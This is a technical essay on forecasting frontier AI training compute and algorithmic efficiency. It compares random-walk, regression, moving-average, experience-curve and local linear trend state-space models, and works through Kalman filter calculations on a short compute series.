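Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how far a random-walk forecast should miss. The true value τ years ahead is today's value plus τ times the true drift plus τ new shocks. The forecast is today's value plus τ times the estimated drift. Subtracting one from the other gives the error:

$$\mathcal{E} = \tau(\mu - \hat{\mu}) + \sum_{i=t+1}^{t+\tau} n_i$$

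The τ future shocks are independent, so their sum has variance τK². The estimated drift is an average of m independent steps, so its variance is K²/m. Multiplying the drift by τ multiplies its variance by τ². Because past shocks are independent of future ones, the two variances add:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\mathcal{E}) = K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

The term τ comes from accumulated shocks, and more past data cannot reduce it. The term τ²/m comes from the error in the estimated drift. It shrinks as the series gets longer but grows with the square of the horizon, because an error in the growth rate adds to the forecast error every year. The two terms are equal when the horizon in years equals the number of past steps.

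An analyst also has to estimate K, so the normal distribution is replaced by Student's t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails. Relative to the estimated K², the expected squared error rises by a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3). This factor is close to one for a long series, two for five steps and infinite for three.

For a regression on n points, the forecast variance at a future date t* is

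$$\sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{1}{n} + \frac{(t^{*} - \bar{t}\,)^2}{\sum_t (t - \bar{t}\,)^2}\right)$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the errors around the line and t̄ is the average date. With enough data the bracket approaches one at any horizon, and the interval for 2040 becomes as narrow as the interval for 2027.

### Both baselines on the example series

The five yearly steps of the example series (0.8, 0.1, 1.3, 0.0 and 1.0) have a mean of 0.64, or growth of 4.4 times a year. Their standard deviation, K, is 0.57, or 0.55 with the unrounded compute figures. The least-squares line has a slope of 0.61, or growth of 4.1 times a year, and its residuals have a standard deviation of 0.30.

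The two growth rates are nearly the same, but their margins of error are not. The regression gives a 90% interval of 2.9 to 5.8 times a year, and the random walk gives 1.3 to 15. The forecasts differ in the same way:

| End of year | Straight line (log<sub>10</sub> FLOP) | 90% interval | Random walk (log<sub>10</sub> FLOP) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 27.2 | 26.3 to 28.1 | 27.3 | 26.0 to 28.7 |
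| 2027 | 27.8 | 26.9 to 28.8 | 28.0 | 26.0 to 30.0 |
| 2028 | 28.4 | 27.4 to 29.5 | 28.6 | 26.0 to 31.3 |

For 2028, the central forecasts are about 3 × 10<sup>28</sup> and 4 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP, or 54 and 83 times Grok 4's compute. In each direction, the regression interval extends by a factor of 12 and the random-walk interval by a factor of about 450. Accumulated shocks contribute 3 to the bracketed term of the random-walk variance, and the uncertain drift contributes 9/5, or 1.8.

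The random-walk interval includes values that cannot occur, because a record series can never fall. Its lower end is below the current 26.7, and the model gives about a 10% chance that the record will be lower at the end of 2028 than at the end of 2025. The error comes from assuming normal shocks, which are as likely to lie below the drift as above it.

The width of the interval is also poorly determined. With only five steps, a 90% interval for K runs from 0.37 to 1.35. The mid-year version of the series has almost the same growth rate (4.0 times a year) but a K of only 0.39. Its 90% interval three years ahead extends a factor of about 70 in each direction. Moving the measurement date by six months therefore cuts the stated uncertainty more than sixfold, although the training runs are the same.

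The doubtful FLAN estimate for 2021 does not affect the random walk's drift, because 2021 is not an end point. If the true value were 24.0, K would fall from 0.57 to 0.51 and the central forecast would stay the same. An error in the Grok 4 estimate would matter much more, because it would affect both the random walk's starting level and its drift. If that estimate were 0.3 too high, the random-walk forecast for 2028 would be 0.48 too high, a factor of three, and the regression forecast would be 0.29 too high.

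### Tests on 53 technologies

Six data points are too few to show which model is better. The statistical tests economists use to check whether shocks to a series are permanent have little power even on series of 15 or 20 points. Farmer and Lafond therefore pooled evidence from many technologies. They began with yearly cost records for 66 products, including transistors, solar modules, polystyrene and beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount.

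They tested the random walk by hindcasting, which means forecasting from past dates using only the data up to then. For each technology they took six consecutive years, estimated the drift and K from the five steps, and forecast every later year on record up to 20 years ahead. They repeated this with the window moved forward one year at a time, which produced 6,391 forecasts. They divided each error by the estimated K so that errors from volatile and stable technologies could be compared.

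The squared errors grew with the horizon roughly in proportion to τ + τ²/m, as the formula predicts, but were about twice as large as they should have been. Lengthening the window, up to 16 steps, reduced the errors about as much as it would if each technology's drift were constant. At long horizons, costs tended to fall more slowly than forecast, though for forecasts up to 11 years ahead this bias could have been due to chance.

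These results are relevant to the example series, which also has five steps. They support the shape of the error formula but suggest that its intervals may be too narrow. However, Farmer and Lafond selected improving technologies using the full record, which a forecaster at an earlier date would not have had. Leaving out technologies whose progress stalled probably makes the forecasts look somewhat better than they would have been in practice.

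It is also uncertain how well the findings carry over to training compute, which is a quantity of input rather than a cost. In exploratory work, Farmer and Lafond found that production volumes seemed more likely than costs to depart systematically from exponential growth. Training compute may behave more like production in this respect, because it depends on how much companies decide to spend.

Algorithmic efficiency is a closer match, because it measures the fall in compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. No yearly efficiency series exists for estimating K, but the cost data offer a rough substitute. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies had larger shocks. In natural logarithms, K was about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. The central estimate by Ho and colleagues, 0.99 a year, would imply a K of 0.77, or 0.34 in base-10 logarithms.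 An alternative curve fitted to the same technologies gives 0.22 in base 10.

With eleven years of data, those values imply a standard deviation of 0.4 to 0.7 for a three-year forecast, around an expected efficiency gain of about 20-fold. This is only an illustration with a borrowed K. It also extrapolates beyond the data, because the efficiency growth rate is slightly higher than that of DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving technology in the sample.

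### Adding a moving-average term

To explain why the errors were twice as large as predicted, Farmer and Lafond let each step include part of the previous year's shock:

$$y_t - y_{t-1} = \mu + v_t + \theta v_{t-1}$$

Statisticians call this an integrated moving average model, or IMA(1,1). When θ is positive, an unusually good year tends to be followed by another. Shocks therefore build up faster than in a plain random walk, and a short run of good years is more likely to make the estimated drift too high.

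There is fairly strong evidence that θ is positive, but its value is uncertain. Of the 45 technologies with usable estimates, 35 had a positive θ, and the weighted average was 0.25. Matching the size of the forecast errors, however, required a θ of 0.63. A statistical test rejected zero and 0.25 but not 0.63. The test supports 0.63 less than it appears to, because Farmer and Lafond had chosen that value to fit the same errors. The higher value may partly compensate for something the model omits, such as a growth rate that changes over time.

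Part of the correlation probably arises because many of the cost values are yearly averages, and averaging a random walk makes successive steps positively correlated. In theory, this alone can produce a θ of about 0.27, close to the average estimate. The example series uses year-end values, so averaging cannot have affected it.

The moving-average term is more useful for setting the width of the interval than for improving the central forecast. When Farmer and Lafond used it to make the forecasts as well, accuracy improved by only a few percent. If the analyst keeps the simple random-walk forecast but the steps follow the IMA model, the error variance is

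$$\frac{K^2}{1+\theta^2}\left[(1+\theta)^2 S - 2\theta\left(1 + \frac{S}{m}\right)\right]$$

Here S stands for τ + τ²/m, the bracket in the plain random-walk formula. Setting θ to zero gives that formula again. Setting it to −1 gives a straight line with independent errors, because this year's error then drops out of next year's value. The two baselines are therefore special cases of one model. For the example series three years ahead, the choice of θ has the following effect:

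| θ | Interpretation | Standard deviation of the random-walk forecast |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | Straight line with independent errors | 0.80 |
| 0 | Random walk with drift | 1.25 |
| 0.25 | Average estimate for technology costs | 1.41 |
| 0.63 | Value that matches the cost-forecast errors | 1.54 |

The example series gives no sign of a positive θ. Its large and small steps alternate, and the correlation between neighbouring steps is −0.85. If the series is measured at mid-year instead, the correlation is about −0.3. Five steps are too few to estimate a correlation reliably, but a negative value has two plausible causes. A very large training run that finishes just before the measurement date brings forward growth from the following year. Measurement noise has a similar effect, because an estimate that is too high makes the step into that year too large and the step out of it too small.

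Measurement noise could be a large part of K. Epoch AI's best confidence grade, an error of up to a factor of three with 90% probability, corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.29. Each step is the difference between two estimates. If their errors were independent, they would contribute 2 × 0.29², or 0.17, to a step variance of 0.32. More than half of that variance would then come from measurement errors, which do not accumulate. The random-walk interval is therefore probably too wide for this series, and the regression interval is probably too narrow because it allows for no lasting shocks. Separating measurement noise from lasting shocks requires a state-space model.

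### Time trends and experience curves

Instead of extrapolating over time, a forecaster could use something that drives progress. The best-known example is the experience curve, in which cost falls by a constant percentage every time cumulative production doubles. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, compared it with the random walk on 51 technologies from nearly the same collection. They modelled the yearly change in log cost, y, as a multiple ω of the yearly change in log cumulative production, x:

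$$y_t - y_{t-1} = \omega\,(x_t - x_{t-1}) + \eta_t$$

The shock η<sub>t</sub> accumulates as in the random walk. Lafond and colleagues gave the experience curve an advantage by using the actual future production figures, which a real forecaster would not have, but it was still only slightly more accurate. The two methods' errors were usually in the same direction and similar in size.

The experience curve and the time trend perform alike because production tends to grow exponentially. If cumulative production grows at a constant rate r, the experience curve becomes a random walk with drift μ = ωr. Adding up production over many years also smooths out its fluctuations. When production grows about 10% a year, the growth rate of cumulative production varies only about a fifth as much as that of yearly production. For solar modules, the experience curve implied a yearly change in log cost of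 −0.1209, and the time trend implied −0.1213.

More variation in the driver would make its effect easier to estimate. Lafond and colleagues show this in their formula for the variance of the experience-curve forecast:

$$\sigma_\eta^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\cdot\frac{r_f^2}{\sigma_x^2 + r_p^2}\right)$$

Here r<sub>p</sub> and r<sub>f</sub> are the average past and future growth rates of cumulative production, and σ<sub>x</sub> measures how much its growth varied in the past. If growth never varied and continues at the same rate, the fraction equals one and the formula is the same as for the random walk. Greater past variation reduces the error in ω but does not change the accumulated shocks.

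The same reasoning applies to a model that explains training compute by spending or chip production. As long as that driver grows steadily, the model will forecast about as well as a simple time trend, but the forecaster must also predict the driver. The model becomes useful when there is reason to expect the driver to leave its trend, for example because investment is about to slow. It also requires a causal link between the driver and training compute, which a shared upward trend does not establish.

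### A published interval and serial dependence

Regressions on AI data often give much smaller margins of error than any of those above. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, fitted a least-squares line to the log training compute of 47 frontier models released between September 2010 and August 2024, using only estimates that Epoch AI grades as "Confident". The line explains 98% of the variance and gives a doubling time of 5.3 months, with a 95% interval of 5.1 to 5.5 months, equivalent to growth by a factor of 4.5 to 5.1 a year.

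The interval describes the average growth rate in the past. Extending it over three years gives compute growth of between 93-fold and 133-fold, but this range is not a forecast interval because it leaves out the scatter of individual models around the line and any lasting shock after 2024.

The interval is probably too narrow even as an estimate of past growth. Epoch AI's 2024 fit to its own selection of frontier models gives growth of 5.3 times a year, or a doubling every 5.0 months, with a 90% interval of 4.8 to 5.2 months. Each central estimate lies outside the other's interval, although both analyses use Epoch AI's data and cover nearly the same years. The choice of models evidently affects the result more than either interval reflects.

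Serial dependence adds a further problem. This means that errors close together in time resemble each other, so each new data point carries less new information than the formula assumes. Shared base models, as in the PaLM family, are one cause. In addition, many frontier models use the same generation of chips, and a wave of investment can keep several companies above the trend at once. If neighbouring errors have a correlation ρ that fades steadily with distance, the standard error of the slope should be larger by a factor of roughly

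$$\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}}$$

For ρ = 0.5, the factor is 1.7. The 47 models then provide about as much information as 16 independent ones, and the interval widens to 5.0–5.7 months. For ρ = 0.8, the factor is 3 and the interval widens to 4.8–6.0 months. These values of ρ are assumptions, chosen to show the size of the effect.

If deviations from the trend never fade, the series is a random walk, and the standard error of the growth rate is K divided by the square root of the number of years. With K = 0.39, from the mid-year example series, and almost 14 years of data, two standard errors either side of the estimate give a doubling time between 4.0 and 7.7 months. Adding a hundred models from the same period would not narrow this range, because they would share the same accumulated shocks.

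The close fit of the line does not rule this out. A line fitted to 14 years of a random walk with the same drift and K = 0.39 would typically have an R² (the share of variance the line explains) of about 0.98, the same as the published regression. When a series grows by nearly ten orders of magnitude, almost any steady trend leaves little variance unexplained.

The Durbin–Watson statistic is a better check. It is near 2 when neighbouring residuals are unrelated and near 0 when they are almost the same. When Lafond and colleagues regressed the level of log cost on the level of log cumulative production, the statistic was lower than R² for about half of their technologies. Econometricians treat this as a warning that a regression may be spurious, and it was one reason the researchers modelled yearly changes instead.

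Epoch AI calculated its intervals with a bootstrap, which refits the line to many random samples drawn from the original models. These intervals still assume independent errors, because drawing models one at a time breaks up the sequence of errors. An analyst can keep some of the dependence by drawing blocks of neighbouring models, or can use standard errors that allow for correlated residuals. Both methods need a data series much longer than the period over which the errors stay correlated.

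Wider intervals would still describe an average over 14 years. Epoch AI found a slower rate after 2018, a doubling every 5.8 months, which lies outside the interval of O'Neill and colleagues. If growth has slowed, whether at a break or gradually, a forecaster needs the current rate, but both baselines estimate only the average over the sample.

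## Letting the growth rate drift with a state-space model

The local linear trend model lets the growth rate change a little each year and estimates its current value rather than its average over the sample. It also gives measurement noise and lasting shocks separate variances, so an analyst doesn't have to attribute all the scatter to just one of them.

### Three equations and three kinds of noise

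The model is the drifting trend of the first section with one addition, a shock η to the level:

$$y_t = \mu_t + \varepsilon_t$$
$$\mu_{t+1} = \mu_t + \beta_t + \eta_t$$
$$\beta_{t+1} = \beta_t + \zeta_t$$

These are the observation, level and growth-rate equations, in order. The new shock η changes the level permanently, as an unusually large training run would if later developers matched it. The growth-rate step ζ could come from companies starting to increase their spending faster. The noise terms ε, η and ζ are independent and normally distributed, with variances σ<sub>ε</sub>², σ<sub>η</sub>² and σ<sub>ζ</sub>².

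Setting some of the variances to zero gives simpler models:

| Measurement noise | Level shocks | Growth-rate shocks | Resulting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | None | None | Straight line with independent errors |
| None | Yes | None | Random walk with drift |
| Yes | Yes | None | Random walk with drift, measured with noise |
| Yes | None | Yes | Smooth trend |

In their textbook chapter on the model, Commandeur and Koopman get the straight line by fixing all the level and slope shocks at zero. The software guide *Local linear trend model* gets the random walk with drift by setting only the slope variance to zero. In the smooth trend, only the growth rate receives shocks, so the level never jumps. If algorithmic efficiency reflects many small improvements, the smooth trend may suit it better than the compute record, which a single training run can raise tenfold.

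The third row of the table is a special case of the moving-average model in the previous section. The negative correlation that measurement noise causes between neighbouring yearly steps lies between −0.5 and 0:

$$\rho = \frac{-\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{\sigma_\eta^2 + 2\sigma_\varepsilon^2}$$

A drifting growth rate has the opposite effect, because one year of fast growth then tends to follow another. Drift could therefore explain some of the positive correlation that Farmer and Lafond found in technology costs, which measurement noise cannot explain.

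### The Kalman filter step by step

The Kalman filter estimates the hidden level and growth rate one observation at a time. *AI-Aided Kalman Filters* (2024) describes two stages, prediction and update, which are easier to follow when split into four steps.

At each date the filter holds an estimate m of the level and an estimate b of the growth rate. It also holds the variances of their errors, P<sub>μ</sub> and P<sub>β</sub>, and the errors' covariance, P<sub>μβ</sub>. A minus sign marks a prediction made before the new observation arrives.

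**Predict.** The level rises by the estimated growth rate, the rate stays the same, and the uncertainty grows:

$$m^- = m + b, \qquad b^- = b$$
$$P_\mu^- = P_\mu + 2P_{\mu\beta} + P_\beta + \sigma_\eta^2, \qquad P_{\mu\beta}^- = P_{\mu\beta} + P_\beta, \qquad P_\beta^- = P_\beta + \sigma_\zeta^2$$

**Compare.** The surprise e is the observation minus the prediction, and V is the variance that the model expects it to have:

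$$e = y - m^-, \qquad V = P_\mu^- + \sigma_\varepsilon^2$$

**Weight.** Two weights set how much of the surprise goes to the level and how much to the growth rate:

$$k_\mu = \frac{P_\mu^-}{V}, \qquad k_\beta = \frac{P_{\mu\beta}^-}{V}$$

**Update.** The estimates move by their share of the surprise, and the uncertainty shrinks:

$$m = m^- + k_\mu e, \qquad b = b^- + k_\beta e$$
$$P_\mu = (1-k_\mu)P_\mu^-, \qquad P_{\mu\beta} = (1-k_\mu)P_{\mu\beta}^-, \qquad P_\beta = P_\beta^- - k_\beta P_{\mu\beta}^-$$

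The covariance lets us learn about the growth rate from observations of the level alone. If growth was faster than estimated, the level will probably be higher than predicted, so an observation above the prediction is evidence of faster growth.

The calculation below runs the filter on the example series with standard deviations of 0.3 for measurement noise, 0.2 for level shocks and 0.1 for growth-rate shocks. The value for measurement noise is close to the error implied by Epoch AI's best confidence grade. The value for level shocks is a compromise, because after subtracting that much measurement noise, the year-end steps leave some variance for lasting shocks and the mid-year steps leave none. The value for growth-rate shocks is an assumption, which means that growth of fivefold a year could typically change to fourfold or about sixfold by the next year.

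The filter starts at the end of 2020 with a level of 23.5, which has a variance of 0.09 from measurement noise. The starting growth rate is 0.60, with a standard deviation of 0.3, based on the six-month doubling time in Epoch AI's 2022 study. That study used some data from after 2020, so this example is an illustration, not a test of what a forecaster could have known at the time.

For 2021, the predicted level is 23.5 + 0.6 = 24.1, with a variance of 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.22. The record was 24.3, a surprise of 0.2 with an expected variance of 0.22 + 0.09 = 0.31. The weights are 0.22/0.31 = 0.71 for the level and 0.09/0.31 = 0.29 for the growth rate. The estimated level becomes 24.1 + 0.71 × 0.2 = 24.24, and the growth rate becomes 0.60 + 0.29 × 0.2 = 0.66.

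For 2022, the predicted level is 24.24 + 0.66 = 24.90, with a variance of 0.23. The record was only 24.4, a surprise of −0.5 with an expected variance of 0.32. The weights are 0.72 and 0.31, so the level estimate falls to 24.54 and the growth rate to 0.50. The filter therefore lowers its growth estimate by 0.16 after a shortfall of half an order of magnitude. Continuing to 2025 gives:

| Year | Record | Predicted | Surprise | Filtered level | Filtered growth rate | Smoothed growth rate |
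|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 23.5 | | | 23.50 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| 2021 | 24.3 | 24.10 | 0.20 | 24.24 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| 2022 | 24.4 | 24.90 | −0.50 | 24.54 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| 2023 | 25.7 | 25.04 | 0.66 | 25.51 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| 2024 | 25.7 | 26.18 | −0.48 | 25.85 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| 2025 | 26.7 | 26.42 | 0.28 | 26.61 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

Each growth rate in the table applies to the following year. The last filtered value, 0.63, corresponds to 4.2-fold growth per year, with a 90% interval of 2.1 to 8.5.

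The weights depend only on the variances and the starting uncertainty, so an analyst could calculate them before seeing any data. A surprise of 2.0 therefore moves the estimates ten times as far as a surprise of 0.2, even when a mistaken compute estimate is the more likely explanation, which is a weakness of assuming normal noise. *An Extended Score-Driven Dynamic Factor Model* (Artemova, van Dijk and Vladimirov, 2025) shows that a score-driven model can make the same update once the weights have settled but treats the updated estimates as exact.

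### Filtering and smoothing

A filtered estimate uses only data up to its own date, while a smoothed estimate uses the whole series. The usual way to compute smoothed estimates is the Rauch–Tung–Striebel smoother, which runs the Kalman filter forward, then works backward from the last date, correcting each estimate with the data that came after it.

In the example series, the filtered growth rate drops to 0.50 in 2022, rises to 0.68 in 2023 and falls again in 2024, while the smoothed rate stays between 0.61 and 0.63 throughout. Given the later data, the model attributes almost all the unevenness to measurement noise and level shocks, so the dips in the filtered rate are not evidence that growth slowed.

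Smoothed estimates are better for describing history, but a test of past forecasts has to use filtered ones, because a forecaster in 2022 did not have the 2023 data. The two are identical at the last date, so the choice between them does not affect a forecast from today.

The model also reacts slowly to a structural break, because its growth rate changes in small steps. With the weights from 2025 and no other noise, the estimated rate would reflect about 21% of a sudden change in the growth rate after one year, 45% after two and 65% after three. A larger σ<sub>ζ</sub> would speed this up, but it would also make the estimate more sensitive to noise.

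### How drift widens the forecast

The central forecast extends the last filtered level at the last filtered growth rate. For the end of 2028, this gives 26.61 + 3 × 0.63 = 28.5, or about 3 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP, close to both baselines. The variance of the forecast h years ahead is

$$P_\mu + 2hP_{\mu\beta} + h^2P_\beta + h\sigma_\eta^2 + \frac{(h-1)h(2h-1)}{6}\sigma_\zeta^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2$$

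The first three terms come from uncertainty about the current level and growth rate. The fourth comes from future level shocks, which add up as in a random walk.

The term with σ<sub>ζ</sub>² grows roughly with the cube of the horizon. A growth-rate shock in the first year affects the level in every later year, so it contributes h − 1 times its size to the final level. A shock one year later contributes h − 2 times its size, and so on. This term is therefore proportional to the sum of the squares 1² + 2² + … + (h − 1)², which is close to h³/3 for long horizons.

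| Years ahead | Current level and rate | Level shocks | Growth-rate shocks | Total variance, with measurement noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 1.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 1.69 |
| 10 | 3.85 | 0.40 | 2.85 | 7.19 |

Future changes in the growth rate contribute 7% of the forecast variance at three years and 40% at ten. Uncertainty about today's growth rate contributes much more than these changes at three years. The 90% interval for 2028 extends a factor of 26 in each direction, compared with a factor of 12 for the straight line and about 450 for the random walk. This interval is calculated as if the three variances were known, although the series contains very little information about them.

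### Adapting the model to compute and efficiency data

Year-end records are convenient for calculation, but the filter can also use models at their actual release dates. If Δ is the time between two releases in years, the predicted level rises by Δ times the growth rate. The process noise added between the two dates has the following variances and covariance:

$$\text{level: } \sigma_\eta^2\Delta + \tfrac{1}{3}\sigma_\zeta^2\Delta^3, \qquad \text{rate: } \sigma_\zeta^2\Delta, \qquad \text{covariance: } \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma_\zeta^2\Delta^2$$

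These formulas assume that the growth rate drifts continuously between releases. Over the 23 days that Jurassic-1-Jumbo held the record, the rate would typically change by 0.025, compared with 0.1 over a year. If two models come out on the same day, Δ is zero and the filter updates twice without a prediction step in between.

The measurement variance can also differ between observations. *Computation-Aware Kalman Filtering with Model Selection for Neural Dynamics* (2026) gives the general form, with a separate noise covariance for each observation. If errors are normally distributed, Epoch AI's three confidence grades correspond to standard deviations of about 0.29, 0.61 and 0.91. If the low-precision estimate for Gemini 1.0 Ultra has a standard deviation of 0.61, the 2023 surprise raises the estimated growth rate from 0.50 to 0.59 instead of 0.68.

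In a sample of the ten largest models, much of the scatter reflects real differences in size, so the measurement variance should cover the spread of frontier models around the trend as well as the error in the compute estimates. Models that share a base run, such as the PaLM family, also need a shared error term.

When a value is missing, the filter makes its prediction and skips the update. We could treat 2024 as missing, because the series only repeated the 2023 estimate that year. This changes the final growth rate from 0.63 to 0.64, but discards the information that no larger run was known in 2024. A more complete model would keep Gemini's estimation error as an additional hidden quantity until another model took the record.

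If the record for 2026 stays unknown, the estimated growth rate remains 0.63 and its standard deviation rises from 0.18 to 0.21. This treatment is right only if data are missing for reasons unrelated to compute, which is doubtful at the frontier.

An analyst can model compute and efficiency together by giving each its own level and growth rate and letting their shocks be correlated. For the growth-rate shocks, the covariance matrix is

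$$\begin{pmatrix} \sigma_C^2 & \rho\,\sigma_C\sigma_A \\ \rho\,\sigma_C\sigma_A & \sigma_A^2 \end{pmatrix}$$

where C stands for compute, A for efficiency and ρ for the correlation. A positive ρ is plausible because an investment boom can pay for both larger training runs and more research. The measurement errors probably have a negative correlation, for the reason given in the second section. The joint model can allow for both at once.

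If the shocks are correlated, data on one series also change the estimate for the other. Suppose efficiency's growth rate is half as uncertain as compute's and the errors in the two estimates have a correlation of 0.5. The surprise that lowered the compute growth rate by 0.16 in 2022 would then lower the efficiency growth rate by 0.04, even without any new efficiency data. But without a reliable yearly efficiency series, an analyst has to assume a value for ρ.

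### Why the estimated drift is often zero

The usual way to choose the variances is to run the filter with many combinations of them and keep the one with the highest likelihood. With normal noise, the log-likelihood depends only on the surprises and their expected variances:

$$\log L = -\frac{1}{2}\sum_t \left(\log 2\pi + \log V_t + \frac{e_t^2}{V_t}\right)$$

The last term penalises forecast errors that are large relative to the model's predicted variance, and the log V term penalises a predicted variance that is too large for the errors that occur.

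The following runs use the same starting point, measurement noise and level shocks as before, and change only the size of the growth-rate shocks:

| σ<sub>ζ</sub> | Likelihood relative to zero drift | Growth rate for 2026 | Standard deviation of the rate | 90% interval for 2028, factor up or down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.11 | 12 |
| 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.18 | 26 |
| 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.29 | 94 |
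| 0.3 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 355 |

Zero has the highest likelihood among these values. If the model is correct, the five squared surprises, each divided by its expected variance, should add up to about five. With no drift they add up to 3.5, so the surprises are already smaller than expected, and extra variance makes the fit worse. The best fit might well be a negative variance if the formula allowed one, but zero is the lowest value that makes sense.

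This does not show that the growth rate was constant. The likelihood at a σ<sub>ζ</sub> of 0.3 is only 2.3 times lower than at zero, which is far too small a difference to rule out 0.3. Yet that value makes the forecast interval almost 30 times wider in each direction. With a σ<sub>ζ</sub> of 0.1, the growth rate would typically change by 0.2 between the first and last yearly steps. Measurement noise and level shocks together have a standard deviation of 0.47 in a single step, so they can easily hide such a change.

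Variance estimates of zero are a known problem in short series. Shephard and Harvey (1990), in *On the Probability of Estimating a Deterministic Component*, studied the local level model, which has a drifting level but no growth rate. They found that the initial conditions strongly affect the behaviour of the maximum-likelihood estimate of the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the variance of the level shocks divided by that of the measurement noise. Estima's software manual *LOCALDLM Procedure* warns that the estimated variance of the level shocks in a local trend model is frequently zero.

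The starting assumptions matter for the example series too. The runs above use an informative starting growth rate. A common alternative is a diffuse start, which gives the initial level and growth rate such large variances that the data determine both. The first two observations are then used to estimate the starting level and growth rate, leaving four surprises to estimate three variances. The variance estimates can also depend on where the search for them begins, and the documentation of statsmodels, a Python statistics library, advises against starting the variances at zero.

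An analyst who gets an estimate of zero for the variance of the growth rate's drift should therefore check how quickly the likelihood falls as that variance rises. If it falls slowly, the data don't rule out drift, and switching to a constant-growth model would make the forecast interval too narrow.

### Using a prior for the drift

A Bayesian analysis averages the forecast over all plausible values of σ<sub>ζ</sub> instead of choosing one, weighting each value by its posterior probability. The analyst gets the posterior by multiplying the likelihood by a prior, which gives the probability of each value before seeing the data. Unless the prior rules out drift, the forecast still allows for it even if σ<sub>ζ</sub> = 0 fits slightly better.

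With six observations, the posterior depends heavily on the prior. The next table applies three priors to the four values of σ<sub>ζ</sub> above:

| Prior weights for 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 | Prior probability of at least 0.2 | Posterior probability | Standard deviation of the 2028 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 : 3 : 2 : 1 | 30% | 20% | 0.89 |
| Equal | 50% | 36% | 1.02 |
| 1 : 2 : 3 : 4 | 70% | 57% | 1.17 |

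Under each prior, the data lower the probability of strong drift by 10 to 14 percentage points, so the ranking of the three priors stays the same. All three forecasts are wider than the maximum-likelihood forecast, which has a standard deviation of 0.67.

The prior should come from evidence outside the series, possibly from other technologies. An analyst could fit the model to the cost histories that Farmer and Lafond collected and use the distribution of estimated drifts as the prior. This would be more defensible than picking a number, but it would assume that the growth rate of training compute changes about as often as the rate at which transistor or solar module costs fall.

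### What researchers have fitted to AI data

There appears to be no published local linear trend fit to training compute or algorithmic efficiency. The nearest work models noise in the growth of software efficiency. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced for productivity growth:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,A^{-\varphi} I^{\lambda}$$

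Here A is efficiency, I is research input, and c is a constant. The exponent φ measures how much harder it gets to find new ideas as efficiency rises, and λ measures how strongly progress responds to more research. The ratio r = λ/φ is the return to research effort. When efficiency and research input both grow exponentially, efficiency grows r times as fast.

To fit this equation to data, Erdil and colleagues add random shocks to efficiency. In one version, the shocks are normal and become more variable as research input increases:

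$$\frac{dA}{A} = c\,A^{-\varphi} I^{\lambda}\,dt + \sigma A^{-\varphi/2} I^{\lambda/2}\,dW$$

Here dW is a normally distributed shock over a short interval dt. It corresponds to a level shock in the local linear trend because it permanently changes efficiency. The growth rate has no shock of its own and changes only when efficiency or research input does. The model therefore offers an explanation for the drift, which the local linear trend does not. If research spending starts growing more slowly, efficiency growth should eventually slow too.

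The likelihood is the product of the probabilities of each value given the previous one, which works even when the dates are unevenly spaced. But the model has no measurement noise, so it treats every recorded value as exact. An estimate that is too high then looks like a burst of progress followed by a setback, which inflates the estimated shocks.

Erdil and colleagues had their best data for Stockfish, an open-source chess program, with 255 efficiency measurements. They measured research input by the number of tests that developers ran each day. Efficiency jumped in 2020, when Stockfish began to use a neural network to evaluate positions, so they chose a noise distribution that allows sudden jumps. They estimated r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. Dividing the average growth rate of efficiency by the average growth rate of research input gave 2.4, almost three times that estimate.

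They also compared this model with one in which research input has no effect, fitting both to the first 80% of the data and testing them on the rest. The model with research input predicted slightly better. They deliberately placed the 2020 jump in the fitting period. Otherwise, both models would have estimated nearly normal noise, and even with hundreds of observations, the comparison would have depended on which model happened to allow for a single jump.

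Erdil and colleagues had more data for productivity in the United States, with 66 yearly changes, but productivity and research input had a correlation of 0.974. By their rule of thumb, this left the equivalent of about three observations for estimating φ and λ separately. They could not rule out that research input had no effect. Training compute and algorithmic efficiency have both grown exponentially, so using one to explain the other would face the same problem.

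The estimate for computer vision used a Bayesian method and only one observation, a nine-month doubling time from 2012 to 2022. Its half-Cauchy priors allow only positive values and give very large ones a substantial probability. The 90% interval for r narrowed from 0.03–37.5 in the prior to 0.8–2.4 in the posterior, which had a median of 1.44.

Much of this precision comes from the model's assumptions. Erdil and colleagues set the time scale of the prior so that efficiency and research input would typically grow exponentially together, which favours an r close to the ratio of their growth rates. That ratio is 1.45, almost the same as the posterior median. They acknowledge that the choice of time scale matters considerably, and that a single observation cannot show whether the model fits.

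The Epoch Capabilities Index, which applies the common scale of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, is Bayesian but has no time dynamics, so shuffling the models' release dates would not change any of its estimates. Epoch AI's *Publications* lists a report on moving the index to a Bayesian model, by Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry, dated 4 November 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, every model's capability has the same wide, flat prior, and the calculation assumes nothing about how capability relates to release date or compute.

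Any trend therefore comes from a second analysis of the finished scores. Epoch AI describes the highest score as rising linearly by 14 points a year since September 2024. A state-space model could replace that straight line and use each score's uncertainty to set the measurement variance for that score. For example, OpenAI's o1-mini would get less weight than o1 because its published 90% interval is wider (133.0 to 138.0, compared with 140.9 to 143.7).

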